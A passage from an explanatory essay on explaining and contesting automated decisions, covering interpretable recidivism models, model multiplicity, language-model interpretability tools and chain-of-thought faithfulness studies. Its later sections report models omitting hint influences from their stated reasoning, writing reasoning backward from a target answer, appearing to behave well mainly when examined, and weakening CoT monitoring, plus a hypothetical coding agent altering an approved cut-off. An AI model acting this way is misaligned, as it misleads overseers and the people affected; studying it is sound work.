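Someone has to choose which counterfactual to give. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the useful one is the change people would find easiest by their own judgment, which the operator rarely knows. A loan applicant might find it easier to save than to get a better-paid job, and might change her mind after trying. The operator may also choose for its own reasons. The court tool's vendor could truthfully tell the defendant about the missed date, which she cannot undo, without mentioning that her homelessness also decided the label.

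The calculation also treats the facts as independent, though a new job could change a person's income, address and debts at once. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that an accurate model of causes is difficult to build and isn't needed to look for errors in a record. The simplification is more serious when someone uses the counterfactual as advice. In another of their examples, a woman's diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test were 154.3. This describes the model's output and doesn't show that a treatment to change her insulin would prevent diabetes. Similarly, the defendant could put a friend's address on the form and score 40 without changing how likely she is to come to court. Rudin argues that a model people can game this way was probably badly designed.

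A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is fair. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that such information may help to explain a decision, but a defendant who learns that a lease would have changed her label still doesn't know whether a court should hold homelessness against her.

### Rudin's case for readable models

If the defendant could read the formula, she could work out every counterfactual herself and redo the calculations after each update. Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. They can do this by restricting a model's form, for instance to a few rules or a short sum of points.

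Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they are not faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. An explanation can mislead even when it agrees with the model. Suppose that a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race might predict the first model's outputs fairly well, but it would wrongly suggest that the scores depended on race. This argument applies most strongly to simplified copies of a model. A counterfactual accurately describes what the model would do, and Rudin objects mostly to which counterfactual people receive.

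Rudin also points to practical problems in court. COMPAS, the tool in Loomis's case, does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were readable, they could see this and adjust. Data entry is another problem. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, by her count, and if clerks mistyped 1% of them, over half of all forms would contain an error (1 − 0.99^130 is about 73%). But equivant, the company behind COMPAS, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs. If each input is a single answer, the figure falls to about 6%. If the formula were public, outsiders wouldn't need to argue over the number of inputs. Based on the tool's documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't secret.

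She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Whether her rule would exclude many models depends on how often a readable one is just as accurate.

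### The evidence on reoffending scores

Most of the American evidence comes from one dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained from Broward County, Florida. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* counts 7,214 records in it, of which 3,471 show a new offence within two years. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is therefore right for 52% of them.

Rudin and her colleagues applied CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the share of people the list misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place. One resulting list, which Rudin prints in full, works as follows:

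1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared rule lists with COMPAS, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of reoffending. Over ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between rounds.

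*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found much the same with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a model with seven facts about each defendant was right 66.6% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%. A model with just two facts, age and the number of previous convictions, did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

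In its response, equivant objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-fact model on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. That objection doesn't explain the CORELS result, because the CORELS tests used people the algorithm had not seen. But those people also came from Broward County, and the rule list might do worse elsewhere. The company also took the tie as confirmation that COMPAS works. All these models misclassify about a third of people, so the comparison is better evidence against paying for a secret model than in favour of using either kind of score.

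Accuracy can also be a poor basis for comparison. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the work in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found that logistic regression was 68% accurate and COMPAS 65%. Both were 89% accurate for violent crime, but only 11% of the defendants were rearrested for it, so predicting that nobody would be is also 89% accurate. The researchers therefore tested how well models rank people by risk. In records from a southwestern state, the half of offenders whom an existing tool ranked riskiest included 74% of those who later returned to prison. The half ranked riskiest by the researchers' own logistic regression, a simple model using 15 facts per person, included 80%.

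A readable model can still be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending far more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS rule list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. But a lawyer can find that rule in seconds and ask a judge why it should apply to her client.

More recent evidence comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled data on about 17,500 releases and built a scoring system that adds up whole-number points. They tested it on people released in 2019, using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on people who returned to prison and its accuracy on those who did not. The points system scored 70.0%, and CatBoost, a complex model that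 an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi, scored 70.7%. RisCanvi scored 55.3% and missed 84% of the people who returned. RisCanvi is a logistic regression, which is a simple kind of model, so its poor result shows that simple models are not always accurate.

### Patients, tables and images

Recent comparisons on other data that fits in a table are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. On one, logistic regression scored 0.782 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932 and the paper's own method, a network designed to be readable, reached 0.955. A developer who tried only logistic regression might have wrongly concluded that that task needed an opaque model.

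Choosing a readable method in advance is hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets. On tasks that sorted cases into two categories, as a court or clinic often must, no method was consistently best, and the measurable features of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. The study did not test opaque models, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

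In medicine, one promising type of readable model is the *additive model*, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values. A doctor can see from the blood pressure curve how much each reading adds to a patient's risk. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that many hospital risk scores already work by addition, and that people can edit an additive model. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of perinatal mental health among Aboriginal people, an additive model was right 84.9% of the time, against 82.9% for the best opaque model. This is a small lead in a single study.

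Some models that researchers call readable are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models often include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader must inspect as contour maps. These maps can be so irregular that a practitioner cannot check them against what she knows. Models with maps restricted to simple shapes had accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets, and close to that of the models with irregular maps.

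Images, speech and free text are the hardest cases for Rudin's proposal. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, unlike a column for age in a table. No short list of rules works as well as a deep network on X-rays or doctors' letters. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that they are generally the best models where data is plentiful.

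For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training. To classify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. The comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a patient who learned that a patch of her scan resembled an earlier tumour could not tell why the network rated the two as similar. The patient's doctor could look at both patches and disagree, which most heatmaps don't allow.

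### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin has a theoretical reason for expecting good readable models to exist. Limited data usually allow many models of about the same accuracy, and a large, varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. It contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error.

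The same fact is a problem for the people being scored, because models in the set can disagree about an individual. Versions 1 and 2 of the court tool differ only for people under 25 who have a fixed address and a missed court date. Suppose this group makes up 1% of defendants, and half of them reoffend. Version 1 labels them all "not high" and version 2 labels them all "high risk", so each version is right about half of the group. The two versions are equally accurate overall, but the label each person in the group gets depends on which version the court uses. A self-editing system judged only on accuracy could switch between them without changing its test results.

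According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier work found that disagreement between equally good models is greatest near the cut-off and disproportionately affects minority groups. A person about whom the models disagree can argue that an equally good model would have cleared her, without needing an explanation of the one that was used. Checking this may take fairly little computation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small but varied set of models can closely approximate the disagreement among roughly two million.

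How many people are affected depends on the data and on which models count as acceptable. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Although the systems' multipliers varied widely, all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of cases, and two chosen at random agreed 91% of the time. Earlier studies, including some on the COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements narrowed the range of acceptable models, since they also required every model to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation.

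For the remaining cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison and missed 31% of those who returned. The original points system wrongly flagged 43% and missed 17%. Different prisoners would be scored by different formulas, but each score would come from a single formula that a person could check.

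## Explaining language models from their insides and from their own words

To use a points formula, somebody must first reduce a person to a short list of facts. A language model can skip that step, because it can read a whole patient file or case file as text and answer in prose. SHAP and similar methods, which assign each input a share of the output, are much less useful for language models, because the inputs are words or parts of words, called *tokens*, and few tokens mean much by themselves. In the phrase "no evidence of diabetes", for example, the word "no" reverses what "diabetes" would otherwise suggest about the patient.

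The output is also harder to define, because each word of a written answer could have its own set of shares. A large share for a blood pressure reading would not show whether the model treated it as a sign of stress or of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which a doctor would want to check. Researchers have therefore tried to trace the calculations inside the model, while many users ask the model for its reasons.

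### Finding features

Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that it does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do. As a model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. These are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects.

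A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the subjects. It rewrites the list of activations, x, as a sum of patterns from a very large collection:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a *feature*, and each f is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that feature is active. Training looks for patterns that minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

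where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises heavy use of features, so that only a few are active for any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "pregnancy".

A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, uses a related tool called a *transcoder*, whose features imitate part of the network's calculation instead of just rebuilding a list of numbers. Replacing that part with the transcoder gives the researchers a "replacement model" whose steps they can follow. They draw these steps as an *attribution graph*, with arrows from each feature to the features and words it promotes.

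### One diagnosis traced step by step

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to a medical question, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, and a transcoder with 30 million features.

1. They described a woman of 32 who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".
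2. They identified the active features, labelled them and grouped those with related meanings. One group concerned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the question.
3. They drew the graph. Features for the patient's condition and symptoms promoted the pre-eclampsia group, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. That group promoted features for further signs of the disorder, including disturbed vision. A weaker candidate, disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts, was active at the same time.
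4. They suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. Its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

The last step is the most important, because a graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real one. Here the prediction held, which is good evidence that the model used a diagnosis to choose its question. A doctor who knew this could tell that the suggested question was less useful if the patient had already been tested for pre-eclampsia.

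Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published examples are the successes. They describe the pre-eclampsia case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against taking it as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert. In another example, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph included features for two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell whether the model was using the question to distinguish between them.

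The method also does not explain the behaviour of a language model's *attention* layers, which move information from one token to another. The replacement model only copies that behaviour. A defendant might most want to know why the model drew on page 3 of a long case file and ignored page 40, but an attribution graph would not explain this.

### Doubts about the features

A replacement model can give the right answers through different steps from those of the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a toy model with known workings to test the type of transcoder in Lindsey and colleagues' study. The transcoder turned multi-step calculations into sums of one-step shortcuts, and the penalty that keeps the number of active features low favored these shortcuts. The post offers only preliminary evidence of the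 same problem in real language models. In the pregnancy example, this error would have produced a graph in which the symptoms led directly to the question about vision, with no diagnosis in between. The suppression test makes that unlikely, but there is less reason to trust a graph that hasn't been tested this way.

Sparse autoencoders have drawn similar criticism. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained them several times on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point, and found that in one case just 30% of the features matched between runs. Experts who label features from different runs may therefore describe the same model differently. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the randomisation test that some heatmaps had failed, and an automatic scoring method rated features from language models with random weights about as interpretable as those from trained ones.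 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A convincing label is therefore not enough to show that a feature is meaningful, though some features may be, and the suppression test on the pre-eclampsia group is direct evidence about that group.

### Words a model is close to using

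A newer tool produces words directly, without a separate collection of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, from which the model produces its next token. The fraction measures how a small change in h would affect h_final, at the same token or any later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 sample texts. Multiplying a particular h by J, then converting the result to words in the model's usual way, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce sooner or later.

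When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it did so, although neither word was in the request or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing the corresponding activations could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had missed. An auditor could remove such activations to check whether a system behaves well only when it appears to be under examination.

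The lens is seriously limited as a source of explanations for patients. It reads activations called the *J-space*, which account for only a small part of what the model represents. The model could still write fluently and make many routine inferences when the J-space was suppressed. An assumption about a patient might therefore affect a diagnosis without any word for it appearing in the lens. The basic version also handles only single-token concepts, which excludes many medical terms, and its output is mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers.

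Both tools need the model's weights, which a patient would normally have to get from the company that owns them. Outsiders can use the tools themselves on an openly published model, and *J-Space*, a blog post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example. But no such method appears to have explained a real medical or legal decision to the person it concerned. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to test medical reasoning, found no clinical study that had even intervened on a model's internal representations to see how they affected its answer. The review doesn't cover courts and might have missed vendors' unpublished work.

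### Reasons written before and after an answer

Asking the model to explain itself takes almost no work by comparison. In the pregnancy example, Claude 3.5 Haiku went on to write that the symptoms strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, which matched the graph. But in a math example from the same research, the model started from the number it was supposed to reach and then wrote steps that led there, which would have looked like a real calculation to someone who saw only the steps.

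Whether a model's stated reasons could have affected its answer depends on when it wrote them. A *chain of thought* is reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model processes each token it has written as it continues, so this text can affect the answer, though it may also only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have affected the answer, because the model generates it as new text from the conversation so far. If a patient asks in June about a decision made in March, a different version of the model may write the reply, without access to the activations that produced the original decision. The patient may also never see the chain of thought, because many products show only the final answer or a summary.

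### Planting a hint

A simple experiment can catch a model leaving something out. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably had an effect, and the researcher checks whether the model's text mentions it. The score is

mentions of the hint ÷ answers changed by the hint

with both counts taken over the answers that changed. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Those models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did. The exact figures depend on how one decides what counts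 as a mention. Young cites his own earlier finding that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

The difference between the reasoning and the answer matters more to a patient. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that a long chain of thought often repeats parts of the question, including the hint, and a short answer does not. Either way, someone who received only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

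Commercial models can also leave out of their medical explanations what influenced their answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When they added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others did. The clinical equivalent might be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. If the model adopted that diagnosis and explained it entirely by the patient's symptoms, a second doctor might mistake the model's answer for independent confirmation of the letter.

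Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the model's *Safety overview* (2026) states that its *monitorability* is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from signs such as its written reasoning.

### An influence that the reasoning leaves out

One possible defence of chains of thought is that they omit things mainly on easy questions, which the model could have answered without written reasoning. If the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer, whatever influences the answer should appear there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard problems, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease.

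They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients with up to 22 facts each, from which it had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. To measure the effect of a fact, they deleted the sentence containing it and sampled at least a thousand responses with and without it. If p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the chance without it, then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. For example, if the model were right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% when not, R would be 0.2, so sex must have played a part in at least a fifth of the correct answers. A faithful chain of thought should mention it at least that often.

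The researchers looked at patients for whom sex had a clear effect (more than eight percentage points) and whom the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the reasoning almost never used it. An entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, and the reasoning left that out too. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought used a fact or merely repeated it, and it agreed with the researchers' labels about 95% of the time on the thyroid cases.

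The model might have worked out everything else in writing and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check, the researchers took reasoning that the model had produced without knowing the patient's sex and added that information once the answer had settled. Adding it there produced only about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex seems to have affected the answer mostly by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not name it as a factor.

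A patient's sex can be medically relevant, so the experiment does not show that the diagnoses were biased. The models were also small, with at most 31 billion weights, and larger ones might do better. But a chain of thought that omits a legitimate influence could also omit an illegitimate one. The method also cannot identify which answers were affected, so a patient could learn that sex influenced at least one in five correct answers for people like her, but not whether it influenced hers.

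### Removing the stated reasons

The opposite test checks whether the reasons a model gives affect its answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five steps of reasoning, each with a quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, did much the same with six other models and 150 exam questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the concepts changed the answer when removed. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini based its answer on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed the facial abnormalities and the heart defect among its reasons. Its answer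 changed when the researchers removed the heart defect, but not when they removed the facial abnormalities. It also changed when they reworded the question without altering the medical facts.

These percentages probably exaggerate how often the reasons are false, because a patient may have several signs of the same disease. If the court tool's cut-off were 40 instead of 50, for example, the defendant would still be high risk without her age (60 points) or without her homelessness (40 points), but not without both (30 points). Removing one fact at a time would make both look irrelevant. The same overlap may explain why the stated reasons mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which Bolla and colleagues present as a paradox. They suspect that the models take shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but a question with many clues is also easier to answer correctly,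 and removing one clue is less likely to change the answer.

Random variation may have had the opposite effect, making the reasons look more important than they were. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the least consistent model gave its usual answer only 73% of the time on average, so some of the changes after a deletion may have happened by chance. Because of both problems, 10% and 23.3% are poor estimates of how many explanations are true. But the experiments do show that a reader cannot assume that changing a stated reason would change the answer, which she needs to know before basing a challenge on that reason.

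Asking again may not help, because the models' answers were fairly stable over the ten runs but their lists of concepts overlapped very little, by 14% at most on average. Different models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts. Differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap. Still, if a patient took her file to a second chatbot and got the same diagnosis, she would have little reason to treat the agreement as support for the first chatbot's explanation.

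These tests all cover medicine, mostly through exam questions with a known answer. They don't show how often a model would misstate its reasons when assessing a defendant's case file, where there may be no agreed answer and the irrelevant details could include a name or an address.

### The effect on the person who receives it

Readers can't easily tell when a fluent explanation leaves something out. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians rated some models clearly above others, but the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ratings did not measure faithfulness, which would be even harder to judge by reading.

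Suppose a hospital's system diagnoses a patient from a file that lists the wrong sex, and explains the diagnosis by her hormone levels. She and her doctor each check the levels against her laboratory report and find them correct. Both are reassured, and the patient drops her complaint. Without an explanation, she might have asked for the whole file and found the mistake on the first page.

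## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

The patient whose file listed the wrong sex had good reason to challenge her diagnosis, but she needed to see the file to discover it. A more faithful account of the model's reasoning might not have revealed the error. *Contestability* is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It depends partly on information and partly on whether somebody has a duty to hear the challenge and the power to change the outcome.

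Understanding a decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for contesting it. A defendant could follow every step of the invented court tool's formula and still have nobody to complain to. She could also overturn a decision by proving that a clerk had confused her with someone else, without knowing how the tool uses the information. An explanation can even discourage a challenge. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) describes an "explainability trap", in which people trust an output more because it comes with an explanation, even one they don't understand, and a patient who trusts a wrong diagnosis is unlikely to contest it.

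Consent is also a separate matter. Patients give or refuse it before treatment, but nobody asks defendants to agree to a risk score. In slides for a lecture on AI and autonomy, Holm (2024) lists a right to effective contestation alongside rights to know that AI was involved, to get a second opinion and to refuse AI altogether.

### Five grounds of challenge

A *ground* is a reason that a court, hospital or appeals body will accept for reopening a decision. The law determines which grounds are open to a particular person, but these five cover most of the ways an automated decision can go wrong:

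| Ground of challenge | What the person needs | Explanation method that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about her is wrong | The input record | None to find the error; a counterfactual to see whether it changed the outcome |
| The decision rests on an unlawful or irrelevant factor | The factors and the effect of each | A readable model; otherwise counterfactual reruns, with attribution scores as a guide to what to test |
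| The software is faulty | The code, the version that ran and its logs | A readable model, compared with its written specification |
| The system is unreliable for people like her | Validation results for her group | None |
| Nobody with proper authority made or reviewed the decision | The procedural record | None |

Suppose the invented defendant's lawyer reads the input record behind the defendant's version 1 score of 70 and finds that the court had moved the hearing she supposedly missed. With that fact corrected, she scores 30 and is no longer high risk. If the only mistake were her age, and she was really 26, she would score 60 and still be high risk. The lawyer can find either mistake from the record. To learn which one changes the label, somebody has to rerun the tool with the correct facts, but nobody has to know how it works.

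Suppose that all three facts are correct, but the law forbids courts to hold homelessness against anyone. A rerun with a fixed address gives 40 points, so the forbidden factor decided her label. If the law instead forbade the use of age, a rerun would give 60 points. The tool would have used a forbidden factor that did not change her label, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough to reopen the case.

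An opaque model can make this ground much harder to prove. Suppose the vendor deletes the question about addresses but adds the defendant's postcode, and many people with one postcode live in a night shelter. Her lawyer would have to suspect the postcode before she could test it. Ploug and Holm's *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) cites a real case of hidden bias in an algorithm widely used by American health care providers. The algorithm had used expected medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

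Suppose instead that the software was faulty because a coding agent, while tidying the program, had changed the court's approved cut-off from 75 to 50. The defendant's 70 points should not have made her high risk. She could learn from a counterfactual explanation that a fixed address would have changed the label, which is true of the program that ran. But even a perfectly faithful explanation would present the faulty rule as if it were the approved one. She needs the approved specification and the code from March, and the vendor may refuse to hand over the code. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a defence lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City writes that defendants are regularly denied information they could use in cross-examination because it is a trade secret.

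A single case cannot show that a tool is unreliable for a group. Suppose a defendant is under 25 and has no fixed address. The vendor tested the tool on 1,000 past defendants, and its predictions were correct for 800 of them, but for only 20 of the 50 who were also under 25 with no fixed address. The vendor could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy for a tool that is right 40% of the time for people like her. Chance could explain part of the gap because the group is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the group's accuracy is about 28% to 54%, well below 80%. If her lawyer narrowed the group further, to those who had also missed exactly one court date, there might be too few people left to draw any conclusion.

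Finally, suppose that the rules require a judge to consider each detention personally, but the court's system issued the order as soon as the tool printed "high risk". The log shows that no judge opened the defendant's file. She can challenge the order on that basis even if her score was accurate. Yeung and Weller point out that government decision-makers must exercise their authority lawfully, whether or not they use a machine. In the Lokken case, the dispute over whether nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions partly concerns the same issue.

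### The argument against opaque models

These grounds help to test a simple argument for keeping opaque models out of such decisions:

1. To challenge a decision, a person needs a ground.
2. To have a ground, she needs the reasons for the decision.
3. An opaque model gives no reasons.
4. Therefore she cannot challenge an opaque model's decision, and such models should not decide cases like hers.

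People can sometimes get a decision reconsidered without giving grounds. A patient who asks for a second opinion, for example, does not have to say what was wrong with the first. But a second doctor who reads the same inaccurate file may repeat the mistake, and reconsidering every case from scratch would be expensive. Anyone who has to persuade an official to reopen a case needs something specific to point to. This is why Ploug and Holm call a bare right to say "I disagree" empty.

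A person can contest a decision on some grounds without knowing the tool's reasons. The defendant can prove that the court moved her hearing, that the tool is often wrong about young homeless people, or that no judge read her file without learning how the tool reached its score of 70. She does need to know about the tool's reasons to show that it relied on homelessness.

"Reasons" can also mean either what produced an output or what would justify the decision. A model might label a defendant high risk because of her postcode, while a judge could justify detaining her on the grounds that she had failed to appear in court several times. The postcode matters if using it was unlawful, but neither knowing that the model used it nor being able to read the model's formula would settle whether detention was right.

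Whether a person can get reasons from an opaque model depends partly on why the model is opaque. If it is simple but secret, disclosing it can be enough. Even if it is complex, rerunning it can establish true statements about how it behaves. A judge can also give her own reasons, but if her only reason is that the tool's output was "high risk", the defendant has to challenge the tool to challenge her decision.

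The argument therefore supports a rule against letting an opaque model settle a case if its operator won't release the relevant records or allow the tests that could reveal an unlawful factor. It doesn't justify banning every opaque model.

### Whether reliability is enough

The best-known objection to demanding explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more breast tissue would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. If good results can justify a treatment nobody fully understands, perhaps they can also justify an opaque model, and choosing a readable but less accurate model could lead to more deaths.

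Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called *computational reliabilism*. It holds that doctors can be justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to see inside it. For a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, the evidence of reliability could come from four sources:

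- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result comes from the model's core features or from a poor simplification
- its record of success and failure
- expert judgement

Durán and Jongsma add that a separate program that explains the system may itself be opaque, so doctors would need a reason to trust that program too.

Their conclusion is about belief, and they do not think a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and put safety first. Similarly, a judge could accept that a defendant is likely to miss her next court date and still prefer a reminder or a hostel bed to detention.

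Overall reliability also does not show that the tool was right in a particular case. A judge who knows only that the court tool is right 80% of the time has some reason to believe its label, but much less once she learns that the figure is 40% for homeless people under 25. If the testers used accurate records, their result does not support a score based on a false record of a missed court date. The person deciding often learns such facts only if someone challenges the decision.

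The comparison with aspirin is weaker for systems that change. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even an unchanged algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm correctly learns that people in one area have a higher risk of severe cancer because of a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the algorithm overestimates the risk, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to see in any one patient, because once surgeons remove a tumour, they can't observe whether it would have been harmless. Similarly, a court that detains a defendant never learns whether she would have come back.

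Véliz and colleagues also worry about value judgements inside a recommendation. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may rank a longer life above less pain, and the patient and doctor may not notice this if they can't examine the basis for the recommendation. Durán and Jongsma answer that a system should offer several suitable treatments and that doctors should discuss the risks and the patient's preferences with her. This would let her choose without seeing inside the model, provided the list includes the treatment she would prefer.

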